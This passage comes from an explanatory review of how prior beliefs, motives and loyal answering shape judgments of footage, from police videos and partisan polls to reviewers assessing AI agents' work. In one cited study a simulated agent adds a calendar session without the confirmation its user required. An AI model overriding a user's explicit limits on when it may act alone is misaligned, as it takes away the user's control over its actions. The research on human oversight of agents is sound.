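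Participants then read a message saying that the true answer was greater than their guess, or one saying that it was less. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants rated how likely the source was to be truthful. Someone who thinks the answer is as likely to be above her guess as below it has no reason to find "greater" more credible than "less". Her guess already reflects what she believed about crime. But if she would like the murder rate to have risen under Obama, she may find "greater" more credible.

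Participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect was reliable on eight of nine political topics. Ratings for neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the US, fell in between. Thaler found the same pattern in a preregistered replication a year later.

Nine points is a modest distortion. Near the middle of the scale, it means that a wish multiplies the odds by about 1.2 when the message is welcome and divides them by about 1.2 when it isn't. With wishes of that strength, Ann and Beth would end at 12% and 78%, compared with 14% and 75% without them, so nearly all their disagreement would still come from their prior beliefs. People may have stronger wishes about a filmed killing than about a crime statistic.

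The test assumes that each participant's guess is an honest midpoint, a number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. Someone who suspects that the murder rate rose sharply but gives a cautious number has good reason to trust "greater". Thaler checked for this and found it an unlikely explanation. The test also detects a motive only if the question evokes one, and *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) uses the same method to examine which kinds of question do.

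Researchers could adapt the design to video by asking about something viewers can count, such as how many times Victor Harris crossed the double yellow line. Viewers would give their midpoint, the number they think the true count is equally likely to be above or below. They would then read that the true count was greater or less than their midpoint, and rate how much they trust the source. If police supporters trusted "greater" more and critics trusted "less" more, prior belief could not easily explain the difference.

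That would show motivated reasoning about a message concerning the video, but it would not show motivated viewing, because any distortion during the chase would already be in viewers' midpoints. Thaler also found that, on political topics, participants trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them, which suggests that they erred in the direction of their wishes. If police supporters overcounted the crossings and also trusted the message "greater" too much, their wishes may have contributed to the overcount, though an honest expectation could have done so too.

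### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari's test seems better suited to footage, because researchers don't need to know the likelihood ratio. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from the same information, whatever order it came in. But if learning which side a policy belongs to makes people dismiss unwelcome facts, it should affect their conclusions more when they learn it before the facts.

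In the first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans read about real state ballot measures. For each measure, they saw two things in random order: which party's politicians supported it, and a reason for or against it. The order made no reliable difference. Participants rated reasons that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than reasons that didn't. People who sincerely think a policy is good should find arguments for it more convincing, so this gap isn't necessarily motivated reasoning, though many researchers would call it that.

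In the second study, the researchers left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a measure. Participants who learned their position only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure if they had to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their position from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that political motivated reasoning may arise mainly when people are arguing.

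To use this method with a film of a protest, researchers would tell half the viewers what the protesters stood for before the film and the other half afterwards. If this information had more influence when it came first, it must have affected how viewers took in or remembered the film. The cause might still not be motive. People remember a vague description of doing laundry better if they know beforehand that it is about laundry, and knowing what a protest is about can likewise help viewers know what to look for in a film they see only once. Researchers would also need to check whether the reports of viewers with opposite loyalties shifted in opposite directions.

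### Wrong answers about a photograph

Viewers can also agree about what they saw and still give different answers, if some of them give the answer that supports their side while privately believing something else. This is called *expressive responding*, and the best-known evidence for it comes from photographs of two crowds.

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. For *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days. Everyone saw an unlabelled photograph of Trump's crowd beside one of the much larger crowd at an Obama inauguration. Half had to say which picture came from which event, and the others only had to say which picture showed more people.

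| Share who answered wrongly | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photo is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

A wrong answer to the first question could be an honest guess by someone who hadn't seen the pictures. It is much harder to believe that a wrong answer to the second question was an honest mistake, and Schaffner and Luks conclude that some Trump voters knowingly gave a false answer to support him. A few may have recognised the photographs, thought them misleading, and answered about the real crowds. Still, unlike the label experiments, this survey apparently recorded people denying something they could plainly see.

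The original study was not preregistered. In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller.

Even in Schaffner and Luks's original study, only about one Trump voter in seven gave the wrong answer. But loyal answering at that rate would be enough to explain the whole difference in the Women's March study, where Trump supporters were only about eight percentage points more likely than other viewers to report broken windows. It could not explain a 50-point gap like the one in the Minneapolis poll over whether Good was trying to run over an agent.

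Large partisan gaps can reflect sincere beliefs. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) tested whether people who said fraud had decided the 2020 election meant it. The researchers encouraged honesty, offered bets on related predictions, and used a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it.

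### Paying for the right answer

If people give answers they don't believe to support their side because they lose nothing by it, paying them for correct answers should make them stop. In quizzes about economic statistics, payment does shrink partisan gaps, but it also gives people a reason to look up the answers. To prevent this, Graham asked more than 2,800 American adults in spring 2025 to predict statistics that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. People offered the bonus spent longer on the questions. According to Graham, about 40% of earlier published estimates also showed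 no effect.

A gap that shrinks when people are paid is also hard to interpret. Graham points out that people may have been lying before the payment, or drawing on their knowledge in a one-sided way that the payment corrected. They may also have been guessing. In Northwestern IPR's *How does partisanship shape voters’ perception of the facts?*, the political scientist John Bullock says the partisan gap "collapses" when researchers even slightly encourage people to say they don't know.

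Small payments may not make answers much more honest either. Thaler paid participants for accuracy, but a participant who thought a message was 50% likely to be true but reported 60% lost only about a cent in expected winnings. Some of his 9-point effect could therefore be loyal answering.

The video studies described so far do not appear to have paid viewers for correct answers, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a study. The Women's March montage would suit a study of this kind because its makers know what is in it. The timing of the offer would matter because viewers who hear about the money before the video may watch more carefully, while those who hear afterwards can only search their memories harder and answer more honestly. If the partisan difference disappeared under the later offer, it could not have come from false impressions of the march that viewers were unable to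 correct.

### Which explanations the video findings leave open

The surveys that compared viewers' existing attitudes do very little to separate these three explanations. Football fans, viewers of the *Scott* chase and supporters of the police may have had different expectations or wishes, or a side to defend in their answers. The experiments separate the explanations better.

| Finding | Prior belief | Motive | Loyal answering |
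|---|---|---|---|
| A change in the protesters' cause moved opposed viewers in opposite directions | Possible, if they expected opposite behaviour | Possible | Possible |
| Hannah's background changed estimates of her test score | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A bad reputation earned a football team more cards | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Randomly assigned teams affected punishment after a staged fight | Possible | Likely | Possible |
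| Partisans' brain activity diverged during political videos | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

Loyal answering is unlikely in the scanner studies because researchers measured viewers' brain activity during the videos. It is also unlikely in the Hannah and football team studies because those viewers had no side to be loyal to.

The staged fight is the best evidence for motive, because loyalties were assigned at random and the teams had no history. The eye-tracking results are also evidence against loyal answering. Loyalty made a difference only among people who looked often at the officer or the rival, but someone who only wanted to help the police could recommend a light punishment regardless of where she looked.

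That pattern doesn't rule out prior belief, even though people who have seen little should rely on their expectations most. Shared evidence can widen a gap in percentage points, as it did for Ann and Beth. Suppose one viewer starts with a 2% probability of misconduct and another with 10%. If they look away, they remain 8 points apart. If they both watch the officer closely and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, they end at 17% and 53%. However, a shared ratio cannot make one viewer harsher and the other more lenient, which is the result some accounts report for the first eye-tracking experiment.

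## Whether footage narrows disagreement compared with no footage

People who disagree after watching a video might have disagreed more without it. Suppose supporters and critics of the police end up two points apart on a seven-point scale after watching an arrest. If they would have been four points apart after reading the officer's report instead, the footage halved their disagreement, but if they would have been one point apart, the footage doubled it. In nearly all the studies described so far, every participant watched a video, so researchers can't tell from the results whether the footage narrowed or widened disagreement. To find out, they need a comparison group that learns about the same event some other way.

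### One arrest in four versions

Roseanna Sommers's *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* follows a survey of arrest videos with an experiment comparing footage with no footage. The experiment used a real case from Louisiana, where a deputy choked a 42-year-old motorist, Donel Stogner, to death while arresting him in the summer of 2009. The Sheriff's Office released seven minutes of dashboard-camera video and argued that it showed the deputy following procedure.

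Sommers recruited 246 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and measured how strongly they identified with the police. Some then watched 49 seconds of the video, in which the deputy slams Stogner's head against the car and puts him in a chokehold. The clip ends while Stogner is still struggling, and Sommers didn't tell any participants that he died. Others read two conflicting accounts. In the driver's account, the officer attacks him "out of nowhere". In the officer's account, the driver hides something in his fist and seems to try to swallow it. Another group read a bystander's account, written by someone who had watched the clip without knowing what the study was about. The remaining participants read only the officer's account, which might be the only one a jury gets if the driver has died.

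With every version, people who identified more with the police gave answers more favourable to the officer. This was true of factual items (such as whether he hit the driver), inferences (such as whether the driver was probably armed), judgments about fairness, and overall verdicts. Sommers then tested whether attitudes mattered less after the video than after each written version.

| Did attitudes matter less after the video than after... | both sides' accounts? | the bystander's account? | the officer's account alone? |
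|---|---|---|---|
| Factual items | No clear difference | No clear difference | Yes |
| Inferences | No clear difference | No clear difference | Borderline |
| Fairness | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict | No clear difference | Yes | Borderline |

When Sommers compared all four versions at once, the differences were not statistically significant for any type of question, though they came close for factual questions. She concludes that video is probably no worse than testimony, but that her results don't show it to be better.

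With only about 60 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit from the video. If the correlation between attitudes and answers was 0.5 among people who read about the arrest and 0.25 among those who watched it, groups of this size would detect that difference only about a third of the time. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the video removed the link almost completely. The lack of a reliable difference between the versions therefore does not show that they are equal. The four significant or borderline results in the table all favour the video, which hints at some benefit, but chance can easily produce a significant result among twelve comparisons.

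The written accounts also left little for the video to correct, because Sommers based all of them on the clip. Even the officer's account includes an elbow to the back of the driver's neck and two arms around his neck and chest. An officer who knows there is no recording can leave out these details, and people who read his report may never find out. The experiment mostly compares watching an arrest with reading a fairly accurate description of it, and footage may matter much more when the description is false.

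Sommers also asked people how confident they were in their verdict and how hard it would be to change their minds. Those who identified strongly with the police were more certain after watching the video than after reading about the arrest, while those who identified weakly were not. Greater certainty can be reasonable, since a video of an arrest is better evidence than a paragraph about it. But it could make a jury's deliberations harder if the members most sympathetic to the officer become less willing to listen and no closer to the others' view. This result comes from the same small groups, so it also needs to be replicated.

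### People who chose to watch

Pollsters asked Americans nationwide whether the shooting of Renee Good in January 2026 was justified. Quinnipiac University found that voters called it unjustified by 53% to 35%. In a YouGov poll of 1,129 adult citizens on January 9–11, 70% had seen video, and respondents called the shooting unjustified by 53% to 28%. Among Republicans in that poll, 61% thought it was justified and 15% thought it was not, while 88% of Democrats thought it was not. Marquette Law School (2026), which finished most of its interviews before January 24, found that 62% of adults called it unjustified and 37% justified. The percentages vary partly because the polls differ in how many people gave no opinion, but all of them show a large gap between the parties.

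The video initially seemed to widen that gap. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why videos of ICE in Minnesota are a ‘breakthrough moment’ online* (2026), the YouGov data journalist David Montgomery said that Democrats who saw the video were "becoming even more convinced" that the shooting was unjustified, while Republicans were having "the exact opposite reaction".

This interpretation relied on people who had chosen to watch. People who seek out such a video tend to follow the news, and many already have firm opinions. They may also have watched different clips. A recording apparently made by Ross first appeared on a right-leaning news outlet, and Shannon McGregor, who studies social media and politics, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that whoever shared it there probably thought it would clear him.

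Polls about a second shooting show that comparing viewers with non-viewers can mislead. On January 24, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed another resident, Alex Pretti. In one YouGov poll, 66% of people who had seen video of his death called the shooting unjustified and 21% called it justified, compared with 38% and 16% of people who had not seen it. Nearly half of the non-viewers had no opinion, so the higher percentages for both opinions among viewers do not necessarily mean that video hardened everyone's views. Among people with an opinion, about 76% of viewers and 70% of non-viewers thought the shooting was unjustified. Even that small difference may have nothing to do with the footage, since YouGov noted about another of its polls on the shooting that more Democrats than Republicans had watched.

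### People whom chance selected

YouGov avoided this problem with an experiment on January 16–19. Before asking about Good's death, it asked a random half of its respondents whether they would watch two short videos of the incident. Ninety per cent agreed, including 93% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats.

| Group and answer | Not offered the videos | Shown the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans: the shooting was not justified | 16% | 24% |
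| Republicans: Good did not threaten agents | 9% | 24% |
| Republicans: Good was not trying to run over an agent | 14% | 23% |
| Democrats: Good did not follow orders | 27% | 47% |
| Independents: the shooting was not justified | 53% | 64% |
| Independents: Good did not threaten agents | 46% | 60% |
| Independents: Good was not trying to run over an agent | 49% | 61% |
| Independents: Good did not follow orders | 45% | 65% |

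On these questions, both parties moved towards the other side's account. Democrats became more willing to say that Good had disobeyed the agents, and Republicans became less inclined to see her as a threat. Independents moved in both directions, with more saying that she had disobeyed and more saying that the shooting was unjustified. The videos apparently supported part of each side's account, so they could bring the two parties closer together.

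Republicans also showed no sign of giving the videos less weight than independents did. The odds of calling the shooting unjustified rose by a factor of about 1.6 among independents and about 1.7 among Republicans. Viewers who start from different beliefs but reason alike would produce a pattern like this, although the share of a group that calls the shooting unjustified isn't the same as the probability any one person assigns to that view.

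The narrowing was modest. About three-quarters of the Republicans who watched still did not call the shooting unjustified, and YouGov describes the reduction in the party gaps as slight. Its article also highlights answers that changed. YouGov also asked whether Good's car had hit an agent, but the article does not report whether the videos changed the answers to that question, so the average effect across all the questions may have been smaller. If each half of the sample included about 250 Republicans, which is plausible for a national poll, the 8-point difference over whether the shooting was justified would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The shifts of 15 and 20 points are less likely to be due to chance.

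Refusals also complicate the comparison, because YouGov compared people who watched the videos with everyone who wasn't offered them, including people who would have refused. If the Democrats who refused were the ones most convinced that Good had done nothing wrong, leaving them out would raise the share of Democratic viewers who said she disobeyed, even if the videos changed nobody's mind.

This bias could have exaggerated the following two effects, but it could not fully explain them. About 89% of the Democrats who were offered the video watched it, and 47% of those said Good had not followed orders. Even if none of those who refused would have said this, that is 42% of all Democrats offered the video, 15 points above the 27% among Democrats who were not offered it. The same calculation for Republicans gives 22% calling the shooting unjustified, against 16% among those not offered the video.

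YouGov checked for the bias by looking only at people who had seen video of the shooting before the survey. In this group, 95% agreed to watch, compared with 76% of people who had seen no video. Among Democrats who had seen video before, 44% of those shown it again said Good had not followed orders, compared with 32% of those not offered the chance. Among Republicans who had seen video before, 24% of those shown it again called the shooting unjustified, compared with 11% of those not offered the chance.

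The effect fell from 20 points to 12 among Democrats and rose from 8 points to 13 among Republicans. Refusals may explain the drop among Democrats. But the check also left out everyone who hadn't seen the footage before, and the Democrats among them may have had the most to learn from it.

Because 73% of all respondents had seen video before the survey, the experiment compared, for most people, a fresh viewing with a memory up to twelve days old and mixed with commentary, rather than video with no video. Respondents answered within the same survey, so the results also can't show whether the change outlasted the next few days of argument.

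### Prosecutors before and after body cameras

Prosecutors have more reason than poll respondents to watch carefully, because the footage can decide their cases. In *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer (2026) studied what happened when North Carolina police began wearing body cameras. Until then, prosecutors had relied mainly on the arresting officer's written report. The researchers used court records of nearly four million criminal cases from 1995 to 2019 and identified when 48 counties, which handled 77% of the cases, adopted cameras.

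The counties adopted cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, so the researchers could use a method called *difference-in-differences*. If police in one county got cameras in 2014 and police in another got them in 2018, they can compare how prison sentences changed in the two counties after 2014. Permanent differences between the counties cancel out, and so do statewide changes in the law. The method assumes that sentences in both counties would have followed similar trends without cameras. Harrington and Shaffer found that the trends were similar before the cameras arrived. Council minutes also suggest that the timing depended mostly on funding, and that officers got cameras more than two years, on average, after they were first discussed.

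After police adopted cameras, the rate at which Black residents received prison sentences of at least six months fell by 10.5%. The rate for white residents rose by 2%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Arrests of Black people also fell, but mostly arrests for minor offences that almost never lead to prison. The researchers estimate that about 84% of the fall in prison sentences came from decisions after arrest, such as whether to drop a case.

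To study the role of prosecutors' attitudes, Harrington and Shaffer surveyed 203 prosecutors and linked most of them to their past cases. They asked how often, after reading the police report, prosecutors felt certain about what a defendant had done. On average, prosecutors felt certain in 58% of cases, but some trusted the reports much more than others did.

Prosecutors with different attitudes to police reports treated similar cases much more alike once there was footage. Before cameras, those who trusted reports more had larger racial gaps in their cases than colleagues who took cases from the same rotation. The average gap in the share of defendants sent to prison was 3.1 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a prosecutor who was always certain of police reports would have a gap 1.5 points larger than one who never was. Once police had cameras, trust no longer predicted the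 gap, and all prosecutors' gaps fell to about the level that only the most sceptical had reached before.

The researchers also interviewed fourteen prosecutors and three judges, who gave examples of footage having this effect. One prosecutor read that a man had made "furtive movements", then watched the video and found that "the guy was just sitting there". A prosecutor could see that whether or not they trusted the police. A judge watched footage of a car that an officer said he had stopped for weaving, and saw only someone driving around a bend.

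Cameras may also have changed prosecutors' attitudes over time. With each additional year of access to footage, the share of cases in which prosecutors felt certain after reading the police report was 4.5 percentage points lower, though this result is only borderline significant. Prosecutors with longer access also attributed more of the racial disparity in criminal justice to biased perceptions of Black defendants' conduct. Harrington and Shaffer estimate that such learning explains about a quarter of the cameras' effect on the racial gap in prison sentences. For one of their calculations, they assume that prosecutors' beliefs caused the differences in their cases, which they call a strong or perhaps "heroic" assumption.

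The convergence may have occurred because officers who know they are being recorded write more accurate reports, rather than because footage changed what prosecutors saw. Trusting a report would then do less harm even if the prosecutor never watched the video. Harrington and Shaffer accept this as a possible explanation.

Another weakness is that the researchers surveyed prosecutors in 2020, after all the cases in their data had ended, so experience of misleading reports could have shaped the prosecutors' trust. The researchers reply that this would probably have made trust predict the gap better after cameras arrived, but it predicted the gap less well. Before cameras, trust also mattered in drug, weapon and public-order cases, where the police are often the only source, but not in violent and property cases, which usually have victims or other witnesses. Both patterns support the researchers'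 explanation, although the evidence that trust mattered less after cameras arrived is borderline (p = .05).

The study measured sentences, so it can't show whether two prosecutors would describe the same clip the same way. Trust in police reports did not correlate with prosecutors' race or politics, so it seems to be more a prior belief about the reports' reliability than a loyalty. Footage may correct a mistaken belief more easily than it overcomes a wish to defend one's own side.

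Evidence from other states is less clear. According to Harrington and Shaffer, a study of Virginia found that cameras reduced minor arrests but had little effect on whether people who were arrested went to prison. They argue that with fewer minor arrests, the remaining cases were more serious on average, which could have hidden a fall in imprisonment. *The prosecutor's cut* compared 29,923 Maryland prosecutions with and without footage, and found that footage affected how often prosecutors dropped cases and how often defendants pleaded guilty. The researchers adjusted for measured differences between the cases, but police may record some kinds of arrest more often for reasons that the data don't capture. The American Society of Criminology (2026) adds that the study covered only one jurisdiction's circuit court, which mostly handles serious felonies.

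### When footage brings people closer

Sommers deliberately left out cases in which a video exposes a false account, which is where footage seems to help most. In April 2015, the police officer Michael Slager shot Walter Scott, a Black motorist, in North Charleston, South Carolina. Slager said that Scott had taken his Taser and that he had felt threatened. A bystander's video showed Scott running away, fifteen to twenty feet from Slager, when Slager fired. Other officers did not support Slager as they often do after a shooting, and prosecutors soon charged him with murder.

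Three months later, Ray Tensing, a University of Cincinnati police officer, shot the motorist Samuel DuBose and said that DuBose's car had been dragging him. Footage from Tensing's body camera appeared to contradict this, and a grand jury indicted him. The county prosecutor told reporters that without the video he would probably have believed Tensing.

Both officers had made claims about where people were and how they were moving, which a camera can record. If someone says that a man was close and threatening, footage showing him fifteen feet away with his back turned gives even a viewer who trusts the police good reason to stop believing the claim. The Minneapolis videos were less decisive because a driver's intention is not visible, and whether the bumper touched the agent was a matter of inches. The footage of Stogner's arrest showed the sequence of movements clearly enough, but people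 could still disagree about how much force a clenched fist justified.

Clear footage may establish what happened and still leave jurors divided over the verdict. Juries deadlocked in Slager's state murder trial and in both of Tensing's trials.

Footage should also help most when viewers have not seen it before, because repeat viewers have less to learn. YouGov's experiment supports this only in part. Democrats who had seen no video of Good's death seem to have changed their views on whether she followed orders more than Democrats who had. Republicans who had seen none seem to have changed their views on whether the shooting was justified less than Republicans who had, if at all. The groups of new viewers were small, so the difference may be due to chance. But some of the Republicans who had watched before may have remembered the argument about the video better than the video itself, in which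 case they would have learned something new by watching again.

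## Judging the same AI behaviour under different beliefs about the AI

Two people who trust an AI agent to different degrees might watch the same replay and disagree about whether it did its job properly. No published study appears to have tested this directly by measuring or changing people's trust in an agent and then having them all review the same replay, log or screen recording. Researchers have studied parts of the question separately. Some put different authors' names on identical code, some asked reviewers how much they trust AI-written work, and others watched people miss errors in agents' work without first asking what they thought of the agent.

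### The same code from a person or a machine

Software teams already review a lot of AI-written code. When someone proposes a change to a shared program, called a pull request, a colleague usually reads it and decides whether to accept it. Researchers can show reviewers the same code under different author names.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review code and accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was labelled as either a human's or an AI's, and the code was either simple or complex. The researchers knew whether each revision was correct, so they could count how often participants accepted a bad revision or rejected a good one. Participants accepted more bad revisions when the code was complex. The label did not reliably change their decisions.

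This makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. With about 190 people per label, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often reviewers decided correctly. If only half of them saw a bad revision, the difference in how often they accepted it would have had to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection.

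An average can also hide opposite reactions, as it did in the protest experiment. If developers who like AI judged code with an AI label more leniently and sceptics judged it more harshly, the two shifts would cancel out. To check for this, researchers would have to group reviewers by their prior attitude to AI.

Two smaller experiments did find effects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Huang and colleagues, who told 37 students that pull requests came from a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded the students' eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted slightly fewer of the "machine" requests. The machine was an automated repair tool that predated large language models, so the students may have had good reason to doubt it.

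Tang and colleagues asked 28 people to check and repair code that a language model had written, and varied whether participants knew where it came from. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help. Those who knew its origin searched and checked more and repaired the code better, so the extra suspicion apparently helped. The study was small and used short fragments of code, but unlike in most research on police footage, the researchers could tell who had done better.

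### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. When rating their initial trust that the code was correct, 64.9% rated AI-written changes lower, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated AI-written changes higher. The typical respondent rated AI-written changes one step lower on the scale.

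The reported effect size is −0.77, which reflects both how many people moved in each direction and how far they moved. It would be 0 if shifts up and down balanced, and −1 if everyone who gave different answers had rated AI lower.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
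| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The survey measured stated trust and didn't ask anyone to judge identical code under two labels, so it doesn't show that reviewers would treat the same change differently. Respondents were presumably thinking of changes they had come across, and the AI-written ones may well have differed from the human-written ones in quality, size and risk. Someone who has seen more AI-written changes fail ought to trust the next one less.

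The format may also have enlarged the contrast. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page as the question about AI-written ones, and respondents knew the survey was about the comparison. A reviewer who dislikes AI-written code could use such a question to say so. However, about a third of respondents reported equal or greater trust in AI, so not all of them gave the answer the design might invite.

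Their explanations mostly describe beliefs about AI-written code. Of 225 people who answered an open question, 158 said that AI-written changes were harder to approve. About 40% of those 158 mentioned a lack of knowledge about the project, and 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. These are claims about how often certain faults occur, and they may be true. A few other comments, such as those rejecting AI-written pull requests outright, sound more like a settled attitude.

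A second survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), asked about changes that had already passed automated checks. For all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). There, 146 people gave the AI version a lower rating and 21 gave it a higher one. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. More experienced reviewers were no more or less wary of AI than others.

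Most reviewers report less trust in AI, but Singh and colleagues found no effect of an AI label. One explanation is that distrust changes how hard people check more than what they conclude. A suspicious reviewer who tests a short piece of code will usually reach the same verdict as a trusting one who reads it correctly. The answers to Rahman and colleagues fit this explanation, as 65% of respondents said they run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic in AI-written changes, compared with 52% for human-written ones. But people may also overstate their wariness, or take little notice of a label once they see the code.

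If distrust mainly affects how much people check, two reviewers of a long replay could disagree even if they would interpret each moment the same way. The trusting reviewer might read only the agent's closing summary, while the distrustful one might open the screenshots and find a mistake.

### When the agent's behaviour changes the trust

What an agent does also affects how much people trust it. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, gave 30 students and professionals scenarios that included four logs, each covering a simulated week of an agent's work. Participants rated their trust in the agent at three points in the week.

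The logs differed in whether the agent respected the user's wishes about when it could act alone. In one example, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On Day 4, it adds one without asking and tells the user afterwards. The new session doesn't conflict with anything on the calendar, and the agent has otherwise done the task correctly.

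Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by 1.27 when it went from ignoring them to respecting them. In the log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

That log also provides a hint about whether lower trust affects how people judge an action. By the end of the week, participants trusted the agent one point less than at the start, yet they rated the appropriateness of its last action 4.71 out of 5 on average. Distrust therefore lowered that rating by at most 0.29 points, if at all. However, there was little to interpret, because the agent had either asked for permission or it hadn't. Distrust might have mattered more if the user's instruction had been vague. The participants were also reading about someone else's agent and had nothing to lose.

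Correlations are hard to interpret because watching replays can also change attitudes. If a company found that employees who distrust its agent judge its replays more harshly, distrust might be causing the harsh judgments, or those employees might distrust the agent because they have seen its worst replays.

People's trust in an agent can also differ when its behaviour is the same. *Task-State Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 37 people supervised the same replayed series of agent actions through two interfaces. Their trust averaged 5.54 with a console built around the state of the task and 4.36 with a chat-style one. The experiment measured trust as an outcome, so it doesn't show how more or less trusting people would have interpreted the actions, but it does show that a reviewer's trust may partly reflect the software that displayed the agent's earlier work.

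### Reviewers who miss errors

Studies of people overseeing AI agents show how often reviewers accept faulty work, but seldom include a usable measure of prior trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes close to including one. Its 248 participants used a simulated assistant for tasks such as payments and travel bookings. The assistant drew up a plan for each task, and participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right result. About half could edit the plans, while the other 127 judged them as the assistant had written them.

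In that group, participants said they trusted the flawed plans about 87% of the time, the same as for the good plans. The comparison is imperfect because the flawed plans all belonged to the riskier tasks and some of the flaws were easy to overlook. In one plan, for example, a single step combined two actions, and the assistant later left out a transaction.

The researchers also measured participants' general *propensity to trust* automated systems, which could show whether more trusting people approved flawed plans more often. But participants answered these questions after the tasks, so their answers may reflect what they had just seen the assistant do. Nearly all participants also approved nearly all the plans, which left little variation for prior trust to explain.

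In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it failed to meet a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who frequently used AI agents did no better or worse than the others.

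The researchers did not measure trust beforehand, but the order of the tasks may have changed it. Each participant also encountered defects that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after one of these visible failures, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between. Perhaps the failure made them suspicious and one success reassured them. In interviews before the experiment, one user described a similar change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

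This evidence is weak, though, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for that. The effect appears only when the later cases are split by timing. Without that split, participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

Participants also caught more silent defects in the last three tasks (51%) than in the first three (28%), but their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may have come from practice or from seeing the results of their first solutions before the last three tasks, which taught some of them that the agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

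*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. The second study most closely resembles replay review because participants judged finished runs. They saw a summary of each run with linked screenshots and could open the full log. They recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two formats.

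Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others became suspicious when the agent took a route they would not have taken. Judging the agent this way is a little like identifying with the police, which partly means feeling that one understands why officers act as they do. Comparing the agent's approach with one's own is a sensible way to spot a bad plan, but it won't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying out a sound plan.

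In the third study, a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster but did not make their verdicts noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface were.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 participants did eight online tasks themselves and watched video recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing eight others. They could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. The websites contained dark patterns, designs such as pre-ticked boxes that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

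Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they watched the agent do and 59% of those they did themselves. With roughly 176 answers in each condition, chance could easily produce that gap. Their comments are more informative, as several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." They still avoided most of the manipulative patterns when watching, often by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. Compared with working alone, they did better on ten of the sixteen patterns, the same on four and worse on two.

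A replay therefore influences where reviewers look, whatever they think of the agent. In the eye-tracking studies of police footage, loyalty made a difference only among people who often looked at the officer or the rival team member. If agent replays work the same way, getting all reviewers to watch the agent's clicks would not make trusting and distrustful reviewers agree. No published study appears to have tracked both gaze and prior trust in replay review.

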